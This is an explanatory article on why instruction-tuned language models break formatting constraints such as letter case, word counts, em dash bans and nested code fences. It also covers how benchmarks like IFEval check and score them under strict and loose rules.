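# Formatting and constraint failures in instruction-tuned language models, and how to score them

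## Formatting constraints and the two ways they enter a test

A formatting constraint is an instruction about the form of a language model's answer, such as writing in lowercase, staying under 100 words, or returning data in a format a program can read. Chat models such as ChatGPT sometimes break these instructions even when the content of the answer is right. This is mostly an annoyance for users, but for researchers it is also a measurement problem, because many tests of language models only work if the answer is in a fixed form.

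One such constraint became briefly famous on 14 November 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced on X that ChatGPT would now leave out em dashes for users who asked for this in their custom instructions, which apply to all their chats. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* quotes him calling the change a "small-but-happy win" and writing that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do". OpenAI had released a new model two days earlier, and its announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), said the model would follow custom instructions better than its predecessor.

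The em dash is the long dash that sets off a phrase in the middle of a sentence. Most keyboards have no key for it, so when people use one, it is often deliberate, whereas a model produces it as easily as a comma. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, describes how the mark became an informal sign of machine-written text. People who used ChatGPT for letters and essays therefore had a practical reason to want it gone.

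ChatGPT's default style did not change. According to heise's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI confirmed on Threads that the improvement depended on the custom instructions. Digital Trends warned that the same request typed into a chat might not work. Gizmodo found users under Altman's post showing em dashes that had appeared despite the instruction. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025) highlighted one user's complaint that ChatGPT had replied with an em dash after being told to stop using them. There was also an em dash in the formal apology that OpenAI had ChatGPT write for ruining the em dash.

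Anecdotes like these give no failure rate, and it is hard to tell from a complaint on X which settings the user had switched on. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays from several models, with the ban typed into the prompt rather than stored as a custom instruction. With no restriction, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, wrote 11.51 em dashes per 1,000 words. When the prompt told it to avoid formatting symbols and added "Do not use em dashes", it still wrote 3.86. DeepSeek V3 fell from 8.66 to 1.57, and Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 wrote none under the ban. Freeburg's eight human essays averaged 3.23, close to GPT-4.1's rate under the ban. The models differed widely, though the sample is small.

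### Form and content

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, since lists of questions also occur in its training text. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and often on human ratings of its answers, until it reliably responds to requests. The result is an instruction-tuned model, as all the familiar chat assistants are. Some developers release both versions, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) defines instruction following as the ability to follow users' instructions so that responses fit the intended task, and credits instruction tuning with recent gains in it.

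A request to an instruction-tuned model often combines a task, which sets what the answer should be about, with a constraint on the answer's form, such as its letter case, length, structure, or required or forbidden words. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives a prompt that asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires fewer than 487 words. The sample reply, which names John Gamgee, London and 1876, satisfies the constraint because it is short. A reply of the same length that named the wrong person would also satisfy it, while a correct 600-word history of ice skating would break it. A formatting failure is a response that breaks a constraint, whether or not its content is right.

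Training can also improve a model's content without improving its form. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared methods for picking a small, high-quality subset of training examples. The chosen subsets improved scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but not on IFEval, Zhou and colleagues' test of constraints, where training on the full data did consistently better.

The two sometimes overlap. A ban on certain words, for example, limits both what a response can say and how it looks. Other requests, such as "write with a funny tone", are clearly about manner, but two readers may disagree on whether a response meets them. Zhou and colleagues excluded such requests and kept 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify. Such a program, called a checker, takes a response and one constraint and returns yes or no.

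### How replies go wrong

The violations fall into six groups. Most instructions in this table closely follow the wording of Zhou and colleagues. The faulty replies are invented examples.

| Violation | Instruction | Reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter case | Use lowercase letters only | "the capital of france is Paris" |
| Forbidden punctuation | Do not use any commas | "red, white and blue" |
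| Wrong length or count | Give exactly three bullet points | A list of four bullet points |
| Missing or extra structure | Put a title in double angular brackets | A poem with no title |
| Unrequested opening or closing line | End with this exact phrase and nothing after it | The phrase, then "Hope it helps." |
| Markup or code fences around data | Return the entire output as JSON | Correct JSON inside a code fence |

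Models can easily break a length constraint partway through a conversation. In its announcement of GPT-5.1, OpenAI showed a conversation in which the older GPT-5 was told to "Always respond with six words". GPT-5 acknowledged the instruction in six words, but when asked where to travel in the summer, it wrote a six-word question about Japan followed by another 38 words. Its next reply was six words again. GPT-5.1 kept to six words throughout. However, OpenAI chose the example for its own product launch, and one conversation is little evidence of how often either model breaks the constraint.

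Missing structure matters most when another program has to read the output. *Benchy* (2026), a proposal for a common way to describe AI benchmarks, includes a sample record of a task that requires a field named "total", for which the model returned only a field named "debug". The record marks this output as invalid, with a missing field. A reply with the wrong total counts as valid but scores zero.

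Extra formatting is a failure only if someone asked for plain text. Models often add markdown, a notation that uses characters such as asterisks and number signs to mark bold type, headings and bullet points. When Freeburg asked for a 1,000-word essay without mentioning formatting, GPT-4.1 added about six such features per 1,000 words, which broke no constraint. Freeburg then repeated the request with an explicit instruction to write flowing prose without markdown. Eleven of the twelve models dropped to zero, while Claude Haiku 3.5 still used 0.9 per 1,000 words, which count as formatting failures.

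Markup causes a subtler problem, because a person sees the formatted text while a program reads the raw characters. Zhou and colleagues describe an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model might put the sentence after "P.S." in bold, which in markdown means a pair of asterisks on either side. On a screen that displays markdown, the email ends as requested, but a program that searches for the exact string finds asterisks in the middle of it and reports a violation. Code fences cause the same problem with JSON, a standard text format for passing data between programs. Models often present JSON between two rows of three backticks, which a chat window displays as a box, but a program that expects pure JSON fails at the first backtick.

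### When form is the subject of a test, and when it is only a means

IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, using 541 prompts that each contain one or more constraints. If a prompt asks for an essay in lowercase, a checker looks for capital letters and nobody grades the essay. Later tests have extended this approach. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) applies it to prompts with images, in Chinese and English, and mentions an earlier extension to French, Japanese and Spanish. In such tests, a formatting failure is a failure in the ability being measured, provided that the checker has judged the response correctly.

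A mathematics test, by contrast, is meant to measure whether the model can solve the problem, not how it formats the reply. But the model may write a page of working, and a program has to find the answer in it before it can compare that answer with the correct one. This step is called answer extraction. To make it easier, the prompt specifies where the answer should go, for instance on a last line that begins with "ANSWER:". If the extraction rule finds no answer in the response, the result is a parse failure. Many tests score a parse failure as a wrong answer, but some drop the question from the total, as *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found in an audit of cybersecurity tests.

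The need for extraction grew as testing methods changed. Researchers used to put several solved examples before each question, a method called few-shot prompting, and the model could copy their layout. With instruction-tuned models, they could ask the question directly, as a user would. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, this change took time, and the developers of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, still used a mixture of both methods. Without examples to copy, a model uses its default layout unless the prompt specifies one.

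A mismatch between those habits and the extraction rule can affect a score more than anything else does. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 0 out of 200 before any further training. For 167 of the 200 tasks, the scoring program looked for an "ANSWER:" line. In spot checks, the model reasoned its way to correct answers but didn't consistently write that line. The researchers concluded that the zero reflected the model's formatting, not its reasoning. The zero is clearly a poor estimate of what the model could do, although the spot checks don't establish how many answers were right, and the missing line can explain at most 167 of the failures.

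The contrast is even starker in the cybersecurity audit. The model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole response had to match the reference answer exactly, and 80.0% when the response only had to begin with that answer. In another test the audit covers, the extraction program reads only the last line of a response, so it would miss a correct answer followed by a closing remark.

A test can measure both things at once, and its designers may want that. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models on the website Hugging Face, used to require a fixed closing sentence in its mathematics test. In 2024 ChuckMcSneed asked in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* why that model had scored so low. The leaderboard team replied that the model had not followed the expected format, and that answers outside the format did not count even if they were mathematically correct. It defended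 the rule, arguing that its prompts contained solved examples with the closing sentence, so the test covered both mathematical ability and the ability to pick up a pattern from examples. The team expected a capable model to manage both. Testing both is reasonable, but a reader cannot tell from a single low mathematics score which ability was lacking. The team conceded that it was considering a looser format.

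### Two examples

In **Example A**, from an instruction-following test, a user asks for a description of a lighthouse in at least 50 words, all in lowercase, with no commas. The model replies with the line "Sure, here it is:", followed by a 60-word description that meets all three constraints. The opening line contains a capital letter and a comma, so the reply passes only if the scorer removes that line before running the checkers.

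**Example B** comes from a mathematics test. The problem, which Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) uses as an illustration, defines an operation # on real numbers by three rules:

- r # 0 = r
- r # s = s # r
- (r + 1) # s = (r # s) + s + 1

The problem is then to find 11 # 5. The first two rules give 0 # 5 = 5. The third adds 6 to the result each time r increases by 1, so eleven steps give 5 + 66 = 71. The test required the response to end with the sentence "Final answer is 71. I hope it is correct." The model worked through the steps correctly but ended with `\boxed{71}`, a LaTeX typesetting command that draws a frame around the number. DeepSeek's models typically presented their answers this way, and the leaderboard's old extraction program could not read them. It searched for the required sentence and found none, so the test recorded a wrong answer.

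## Which constraints models break, and why

The prompt in Example A asked for at least 50 words, lowercase letters and no commas. The reply failed only because of its opening line. Recent models rarely have trouble with requests like these, but they have more trouble with exact word counts and acrostics.

### Failure rates by type of constraint

Letter case is now among the easiest constraints, at least when it applies to a whole text. Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, built IFEval-FC, a test of function calling, where a model fills in the fields of a request to another program. The description of one field contains a constraint, such as a ban on punctuation in the value. The user's message does not mention the constraint, so the model has to notice it and adapt the user's words to fit. Skripko first included all-uppercase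 and all-lowercase values, but dropped them because models often passed 90 to 100% of the time, so these constraints no longer distinguished between models.

The remaining constraints were much harder, and no model exceeded 80% overall. Claude Opus 4.1 met 94% of the word-count constraints, but only 28% of those on how often a certain letter should appear and 20% of those on how many words should be in capitals. So capitals become hard when the model has to count the capitalized words. The low rates are partly due to Skripko also removing tasks that models had solved easily on all five test queries.

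*CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in March 2026 on requests in Brazilian Portuguese about eight works of Brazilian literature, using 59 types of constraint in seven categories. Models met 99.1% of the constraints that forbid something, such as a certain word, numerals or question marks. They met 93.4% of those on lists and letter case, 89.4% of those on counts, and 87.9% of those on structure, such as starting with a given word. They did worst on word forms, at 84.8%. A typical constraint of this kind requires at least three words ending in -inho or -inha, the Portuguese diminutive.

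Success rates differ much more within a category than between these averages. Models produced an exact number of words only 21.1% of the time, although count constraints as a whole look fairly easy. With 200 single-message prompts for 59 constraint types, the rates for individual types are based on few examples and could easily shift by several points.

The third study, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), had seven models write marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and internal memos. Each prompt in its test, called MOSAIC, contains between 1 and 20 constraints from a pool of 21. When asked for JSON, all seven models returned it 97% to 100% of the time. But when the prompt required lists made only with dashes, Llama 3.3 70B complied 99% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 42%, Qwen3 8B 34% and DeepSeek-R1 8B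 7%. Even these rates are generous, because a response passed if at least half of its lines began with a dash.

Compliance with forbidden-word constraints looks worse in MOSAIC than in CAPITU. Mixtral 8x7B avoided the words 75% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 81%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above 99%. The age and size of the models probably explain some of the difference, but the choice of words also matters. CAPITU mostly forbids fillers such as "muito" (very), which a writer can leave out without loss. MOSAIC takes its forbidden words from a list of selling points, such as "battery life" for a smartphone that the prompt says has a two-day battery life, so a model has to describe the product without using the obvious words for it.

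The table lists selected pass rates. A range covers the models in a test, and a single figure is an average over models.

| Constraint | Test | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from a forbidden category | CAPITU | 99.1% |
| Reply in JSON | MOSAIC | 97–100% |
| All uppercase or all lowercase | IFEval-FC | often 90–100% |
| Word count within a range | CAPITU | 76.2% |
| First letters spell a given word | CAPITU | 66.3% |
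| Character count within a range | CAPITU | 47.4% |
| No word more than a set number of times | CAPITU | 31.6% |
| Exact number of words | CAPITU | 21.1% |
| A set number of one letter | IFEval-FC | 12–86% |
| Lists made only with dashes | MOSAIC | 7–99% |

The wording and setting of a constraint can greatly change its difficulty. Some IFEval-FC cases require the value of a single field to be valid JSON, inside a function call that is itself structured data. OpenAI's o4-mini failed all of these cases and GPT-4.1 passed 14%, although models nearly always met the JSON constraint in MOSAIC.

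Adding constraints also makes a prompt harder. Claude Haiku 4.5 fully satisfied 85.7% of the CAPITU prompts with one constraint but 46.7% of those with three or four. GPT-5.2, with reasoning set to high, fell only from 100% to 96.7%. In CAPITU's three-turn conversations, where each turn adds a constraint, Qwen3-235B dropped from 94% on the first turn to 68% on the third. The main problem may be the growing number of constraints rather than forgetting, because the prompt repeats every earlier constraint on each turn.

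Some constraints conflict with each other, and the resulting failures are due as much to the prompt as to the model. In MOSAIC, for example, one constraint requires pure JSON, which must begin with a bracket or another JSON value. Another requires a special marker at the very start, so the two are hard to combine. When Qwen3 8B obeyed one, it tended to break the other (a correlation of −0.53).

### Habits from training

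Chat models learn to format answers with headings and lists, and they often do so even when the user has asked for something else. One CAPITU prompt required the response to begin with the word "Observando". Claude Haiku 4.5 began its reply with a markdown heading, and "Observando" was the first word of both the heading and the text below it. The checker reported a violation because the first character of the reply was the heading's number sign. Bonás and colleagues found the same pattern in 13 of this model's replies.

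Headings also broke its acrostics, in which the first letters had to spell a word. Haiku 4.5 met only 37.5% of the structural constraints and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 59.4%, while both scored 100% on lists and letter case. Some of the acrostic prompts may be flawed, though. The one that Bonás and colleagues print asks for exactly eight lines whose first letters spell "CÉU", which has only three letters.

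The second scoring method counts a constraint as satisfied if the reply meets it once markdown or the first or last line is removed, which gives a rough idea of how many failures these additions cause. Under this method, the share of prompts that Haiku 4.5 fully satisfied rose from 73.5% to 84.0%, so about two fifths of its failures disappeared. Sonnet 4.5 gained seven points. GPT-5.2 without reasoning gained nothing, which suggests that its failures had other causes.

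Some habits are harder to explain by a preference for tidy layout. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions and changed only the labels of the options. For example, one version of a question about the organ that collects urine labels the bladder A and tells the model to respond with only the letter. Other versions label it 1 or I and ask for the number or the Roman numeral.

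On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with up to ten options, the models gave a valid label in 98.8% of replies when the labels were ordinary numerals, 51.2% when they were letters, and 44.1% when they were Roman numerals. Many of the invalid replies were ordinary numerals, and when Lim and Lim accepted these too, the number of models with more than 80% valid replies rose from 7 to 13. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the rate for letters to 58.2%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

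The evidence suggests that this preference comes at least partly from pretraining, when the model learns from general text. Lim and Lim compared five of the models with their base versions. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label styles in only five. They conclude that the preference arises in pretraining and that instruction tuning does not remove it.

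The size of the effect may not carry over to the models most people use. Lim and Lim tested only open models, compressed to 4-bit precision to fit on one graphics card, and they acknowledge that closed models have followed instructions better elsewhere. Exact matching would also reject a reply such as "A. Bladder", which breaks the instruction to give only the letter but is a different mistake from answering "1".

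### Letter case and tokenisers

Another suspected cause is tokenisation. Models read and write text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters, often whole words or parts of words. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, may keep a common lowercase word whole but split the same word in capitals into several. The model then has to produce a longer and less familiar sequence to write in capitals, which might make mistakes more likely.

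This is a conjecture about casing failures. The nearest evidence comes from *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), a study that changed the letter case of words in prompts to 13 models. Capitals among lowercase text attracted more of a model's attention, the internal weighting that sets how strongly each part of the input affects the output. In text, the effect appeared in every tested model that did not reason before answering, whichever tokeniser it used. The study did not test whether a model can keep its own reply in lowercase.

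Habit can explain many casing errors as well as tokenisation can. If a model writes "the capital of france is Paris" when told to use only lowercase, it may be because "Paris" is nearly always capitalised in ordinary text. Models pass the casing constraints in IFEval-FC so often that tokenisation can't be much of an obstacle to controlling case across whole texts any more.

### Counting without a counter

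A model writes its reply one token at a time, with no built-in tally of words or letters. It has to estimate the count from the text it has already written and also bring the text to a sensible end at the right length. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 148 words for one CAPITU prompt that required exactly 180, though it met the prompt's other three constraints. Bonás and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to count as they write.

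The pattern of errors fits this explanation. Models land within a required range of word counts 76.2% of the time but hit an exact count only 21.1% of the time, so their estimates are often close. They keep to a limit on how many times any word may appear only 31.6% of the time, because it requires a separate tally for every word in the reply.

Models have more trouble controlling how often a letter appears than how often a keyword appears, and tokenization is probably part of the reason. In Skripko's IFEval-FC, GPT-4.1 met 94% of the keyword-frequency constraints but 22% of the letter-frequency ones. Claude Opus 4.1 met 90% and 28%. A keyword usually corresponds to the same token or tokens each time, whereas a letter appears within many different tokens. Skripko reports only the rates, so this explanation is an inference.

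Models can still meet counting constraints. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, met 86% of the letter constraints, and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning met every counting constraint in CAPITU. A model that reasons can draft a sentence, number its words and revise it before answering. This makes up for the lack of a counter, but it is slow and expensive for a long text.

### Examples that pull against the instruction

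Base models are good at continuing patterns, and instruction-tuned models keep this ability, which is why solved examples in a prompt work. The same ability causes problems when the examples in a conversation conflict with the instruction.

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, created this conflict on purpose. In their experiment, the user first tells the model how to answer every question in the conversation, for example always with "USA". The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 question-and-answer turns in which the assistant appears to have answered "EU" each time. Finally they ask a new question and let the model answer freely. They ran 13 models in two kinds of condition:

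- In five fixed-output conditions, the model had to repeat a set word or sentence.
- In eight task-based conditions, it had to write a full reply in a certain way, such as translating into Russian when the earlier replies were in French, or writing formally when they were casual and full of emoji.

Averaged over all models and conversation lengths, the models followed the instruction in 27% of the fixed-output trials and 43% of the task-based ones. Results varied widely between models. In the fixed-output conditions, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction in 99% of trials, and in 95% after 50 contrary turns, compared with 49% of trials for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1% for Qwen3 235B. General ability, as measured by the difficult science questions in GPQA, did not correlate significantly with performance in either kind of condition. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for why the Llama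 models did so well, but mention Meta's training methods as one possibility.

Full replies, which were more robust than single words, differ from them in two ways. The model has to engage with the question to write them, and they vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller tested these differences separately in further conditions on three models. When a model had to read each question and label it "science" or "humanities", it was only about as robust as in the fixed-output conditions. When it had to write a few varied sentences on a set topic, whatever the question, it was at least as robust as in the task-based conditions. Variety in the replies therefore seems to matter more than attention to the question.

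Compliance also depended on the content of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions that agreed with the facts or with its trained values, such as always saying that the earth is round, in 87% of trials, but followed the opposite instructions in only 6%. The experiment therefore partly measures a model's reluctance to repeat something false or unpleasant, which has little to do with format.

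The setup is artificial, since real conversations seldom contain dozens of uniform replies that ignore the user. But it suggests that formatting failures may persist because a reply that breaks a constraint stays in the conversation and becomes an example for the next reply. Failures don't always persist. In OpenAI's demonstration, GPT-5 returned to six words right after its long answer, but that conversation contained only one bad example.

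### Code fences that close too early

One structural failure occurs when a reply needs one code fence inside another, because a fence opens and closes with the same row of backticks. For example, a user might ask for a markdown tutorial inside a code block, and the tutorial might contain a block of Python. Lee and Kang (2026) studied this case in *LatentMD*. The table follows a typical failure line by line.

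| Line in the reply | Intended role | How a markdown parser reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Three backticks and "markdown" | Opens the outer block | Opens the outer block |
| Three backticks and "python" | Opens the inner block | Ordinary text in the outer block |
| The Python code | Content of the inner block | Ordinary text in the outer block |
| Three backticks | Closes the inner block | Closes the outer block |
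| The rest of the tutorial | Content of the outer block | Text outside any block |
| Three backticks | Closes the outer block | Opens a new block that never closes |

A code block that contains another code block should open and close with four backticks, because only a fence at least as long as the opening one can close a block. Models rarely do this. In September 2026, Lee and Kang tested nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 with reasoning switched off. In 38.0% of the main outputs, the document had the required content but faulty fences. The rate was 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 73.8% for Gemma 3 27B.

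The 38.0% is an average over situations that Lee and Kang designed, so it doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use. A third of the main prompts required a wrapper around the whole reply, and the fences in those replies were wrong 95.5% of the time. Another third forbade a wrapper, and when models obeyed, only 8.1% of their replies had faulty fences. The last third left the choice open, which is closest to normal use. Models added a wrapper to 36.9% of these replies, and the fences were wrong in roughly 40 to 55% of the replies, depending on the content. Users have reported the same bug in tools from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

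Lee and Kang then checked whether the failures came from nesting itself or from using identical opening and closing marks. When they had models use tildes for the outer fence, which markdown also allows, the share of correct fences rose from 7.2% to 37.0%. JSON is a cleaner comparison because it opens an object with one kind of brace and closes it with another. All nine models produced valid JSON every time, even with five or more levels of nesting. Python's triple-quoted strings, like code fences, open and close with the same mark. When the quoted text had to contain that mark, the large models produced valid output in only 31.7% of cases, and the small models in 97.8%. Identical marks are clearly a large part of the problem, though many fences were still faulty with tildes.

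### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before the final answer, but research is divided on whether this helps them follow instructions. It gives them room to plan and count, which should help with constraints, and Wu and colleagues (2025) improved instruction following by training models to write down thoughts first. However, Li and colleagues' *When Thinking Fails* (2025) belongs to a line of work that found reasoning can make models follow instructions less well.

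Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, offers a way to reconcile these results. Users can turn the Qwen3 models' thinking mode on or off, which makes it possible to compare the same model with and without reasoning. In June 2026, Senthil Kumar made this comparison for five sizes of Qwen3 on the IFEval prompts. Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which the models satisfied every constraint, but only by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points.

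Although the net change was small, 10 to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B passed about 28 prompts it had previously failed and failed about 35 it had previously passed, for a net loss of seven.

Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into two groups, Planning and Precision, by how performance on them changed. The five Planning types involve counting, structure or coordination across the whole reply, and they improved or held steady in most model sizes. The nine Precision types got worse. They depend on exact local form, so one stray comma or word is enough to fail. Pooled over the Qwen3 models, the pass rate rose by 5.3 points for Planning and fell by 8.5 points for Precision.

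The groups are somewhat circular, because they were drawn up from the same Qwen3 results they summarise. Other models provide a better test, and the pattern also held when Senthil Kumar applied the same groups to four Hunyuan models from Tencent. Thinking improved Planning by 10.6 to 20.1 points and worsened Precision by 5.3 to 9.6 points in all four, even though it raised the overall score of three and left the fourth unchanged.

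Much of the loss in Precision comes from longer answers. Thinking made the final answers longer on average, and a longer answer has more places where a forbidden comma can appear. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. This comparison leaves out the prompts where thinking changed the length most, so the share due to length is uncertain.

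The other tests partly fit this picture. In IFEval-FC, thinking raised Claude Opus 4.1's score from 28% to 54% on letter counts and from 52% to 78% on the number of commas, but lowered it from 70% to 62% on putting a value in quotation marks. In CAPITU, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B did worse than the ordinary version on counts (82.2% against 90.7%) and on lists and letter case (77.4% against 93.5%). High reasoning raised GPT-5.2's share of fully satisfied prompts from 91.5% to 98.5%. Stronger models may make fewer of the slips that cancel out the benefit of thinking in smaller ones.

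Reasoning also protects against contrary examples. In Camassa and Shiller's fixed-output conditions, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 17% to 64% and Hermes-4 70B's from 2% to 68%. They tested only these two models with and without reasoning, but the gains are too large to be due to chance.

All these figures concern the final answer. Senthil Kumar removed the reasoning before running the checkers, so a capital letter in the reasoning did not cause a lowercase reply to fail. *ReasonIF*, by Kwon and colleagues (2025), examines whether the reasoning itself follows the user's instructions. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. The difference hardly matters to someone who reads only the answer, but it does matter to a user who wants the reasoning in a certain language or below a certain length.

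### Not understanding and not carrying out

A model can break a constraint because it misreads the instruction, or because it reads the instruction correctly but fails to apply it. A checker can't tell from the reply which of these happened. Clearer wording helps when the model has misread the instruction, but may do nothing when it has failed to apply it.

A model's reasoning provides some evidence, because one can check whether the constraint appears in it. Senthil Kumar used a small model trained for web search to score how closely any passage of the reasoning matched the constraint. For Planning constraints, this score had almost no relation to success (a correlation of about 0.02). The average score was highest for prompts that the model passed without thinking and failed with it. Senthil Kumar calls this an execution gap, meaning that the rule appears in the reasoning but the answer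 does not reliably follow it. This is suggestive at best, because a relevance score cannot show that the model interpreted the rule correctly. Camassa and Shiller saw more direct cases with Hermes-4 70B, which sometimes reached the right response in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

The "Observando" reply belongs here too. Haiku 4.5 started both the heading and the text with the required word, so it evidently processed the instruction. Whether it failed depends on whether a heading counts as the beginning of a response. The reply would probably satisfy most people, but it wouldn't work for a program that needs the word in first position.

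Missing knowledge seems to play a larger role in code-fence failures. When Lee and Kang told models in the prompt that outer fences must use more characters than inner ones, the failure rate fell from 96% to 73%, so some models could apply the rule once they had it. A more specific hint, to use at least four backticks for the outer fence, lowered the rate to 65%. In another experiment, the prompt gave the length of the inner fence, and three of the models sometimes matched it instead of exceeding it, so they seem to have only partly understood the rule.

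Researchers can distinguish a failure to follow instructions from a lack of task knowledge by choosing tasks that a model is known to handle. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives small models a familiar task with an instruction that conflicts with its usual goal. If a model can do the ordinary task but keeps doing it after the instruction has changed, the failure is unlikely to come from a lack of task knowledge.

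Asking the model to predict its own behavior is less reliable. Camassa and Shiller had models predict, just before the final question, whether they would follow the instruction or the earlier examples. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, mostly because many models predicted that they would follow the examples and then did. Llama 3.3 70B, which followed the instruction most often in the fixed-output conditions, predicted that it would do so in only 14% of cases.

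## How a constraint is checked

When Zhou and colleagues published IFEval in November 2023, researchers often had people or other language models judge whether a reply followed instructions. People are slow and expensive, and a model's judgement can be wrong. IFEval checks replies with programs instead, so anyone who runs them on the same replies gets the same result. Many later tests copy this design. For example, Multi-IF translates IFEval's prompts and extends them to three-turn conversations, and IFBench adds 58 new types of constraint.

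IFEval's 25 types of constraint fall into nine groups, such as keywords, length, letter case and punctuation. Zhou and colleagues built the 541 prompts by adding one to three random constraints to simple requests such as "write an essay". This can produce contradictions, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They also had it reword the remaining prompts so that a model could not do well just by handling one familiar phrasing. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand, though some faulty ones still got through.

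### What a checker receives and returns

Each prompt comes with a record for the scoring program. For the lighthouse prompt in Example A, the record would contain three entries:

| Constraint in the prompt | Checker | Stored values |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 words | `number_words` | "at least", 50 |
| All in lowercase | `english_lowercase` | none |
| No commas | `no_comma` | none |

The word-count checker reads its limit from this record, not from the prompt. If the prompt set a minimum of 50 words but the record had a minimum of 500, a 60-word reply would fail.

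The scoring program that Google Research released checks the constraints in a record one at a time. For each one, it looks up the checker, passes it the stored values, runs it on the response and saves the result as true or false. It also saves whether all the results for that prompt were true. A blank response fails every constraint. Without this rule, a blank response would satisfy a ban on commas.

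IFEval's lowercase constraint requires a response to be entirely in English and entirely in lowercase, so the checker has to identify the language as well as look for capitals. A description of the lighthouse in all-lowercase Spanish would fail. The reply in Example A fails because of the capital S in "Sure".

### Strict and loose scoring

Exact checks sometimes reject replies that most readers would accept, like the email that ended with the right sentence but had part of it in bold. Zhou and colleagues therefore score every response in two ways. Let f(r, c) be the checker's result, which is 1 if response r satisfies constraint c and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

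- strict(r, c) = f(r, c)
- loose(r, c) = the maximum of f(T₁(r), c), f(T₂(r), c), …, f(T₈(r), c)

T₁(r) to T₈(r) are the eight versions of the response produced by applying or skipping each of three edits: removing all asterisks, dropping the first line, and dropping the last line. One version is the unedited response, so any constraint that passes under strict scoring also passes under loose scoring.

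The edits target common habits of chat models. Deleting asterisks removes bold type, and dropping the first and last lines removes remarks like "Sure, here it is:" and "Hope it helps." Dropping both lines also removes a code fence around data. Dropping the first line would remove the heading from the "Observando" reply in CAPITU, so the reply would pass.

The table shows what happens to Example A if the 60-word description is a single paragraph. The reply contains no asterisks, so removing them changes nothing, and the eight versions reduce to four.

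| Version | Remaining text | At least 50 words | Lowercase | No commas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Opening line and description | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| First line dropped | Description | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Last line dropped | Opening line | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Both dropped | Nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Under strict scoring, only the unedited version counts, so the reply satisfies one constraint of three. Under loose scoring it satisfies all three.

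This result depends on the line break after "Sure, here it is:". If the description had been on the same line, dropping the first line would have deleted it too, and the reply would have failed under both methods. A comment in Google Research's code calls the loose result "an upper bound for following instructions", but the loose method can still reject a reply over a trivial addition like this one.

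Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring can also accept replies that break the constraint. If a prompt allows at most 100 words and the model writes 105, dropping a first line of five or more words brings the reply within the limit. The program drops that line even if it is part of the answer rather than an introduction. They therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

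The difference between the two scores was small for the first models tested. GPT-4 fully satisfied 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring, and Google's PaLM 2 S rose from 43.1% to 47.0%. But the choice of scoring can still change a comparison between models. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) reports that loose scoring raised the results of seven open models on the 300 prompts of IFBench by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3.5 27B led Gemma 4 12B by 7.0 points under strict scoring but by only 1.7 under loose scoring. With so few prompts, each score has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the smaller lead is weak evidence that Qwen3.5 27B is better.

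### Four scores and their average

The program then turns the results for single constraints into two kinds of accuracy:

- Instruction-level accuracy is the number of satisfied constraints divided by the number of constraints in the whole test.
- Prompt-level accuracy is the number of prompts with every constraint satisfied, divided by the number of prompts.

A prompt with three constraints therefore has three times as much influence on instruction-level accuracy as a prompt with one, but the same influence on prompt-level accuracy. Computing both under strict and loose scoring gives four scores. For Example A alone, they are:

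| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-level | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Prompt-level | 0 | 1 |

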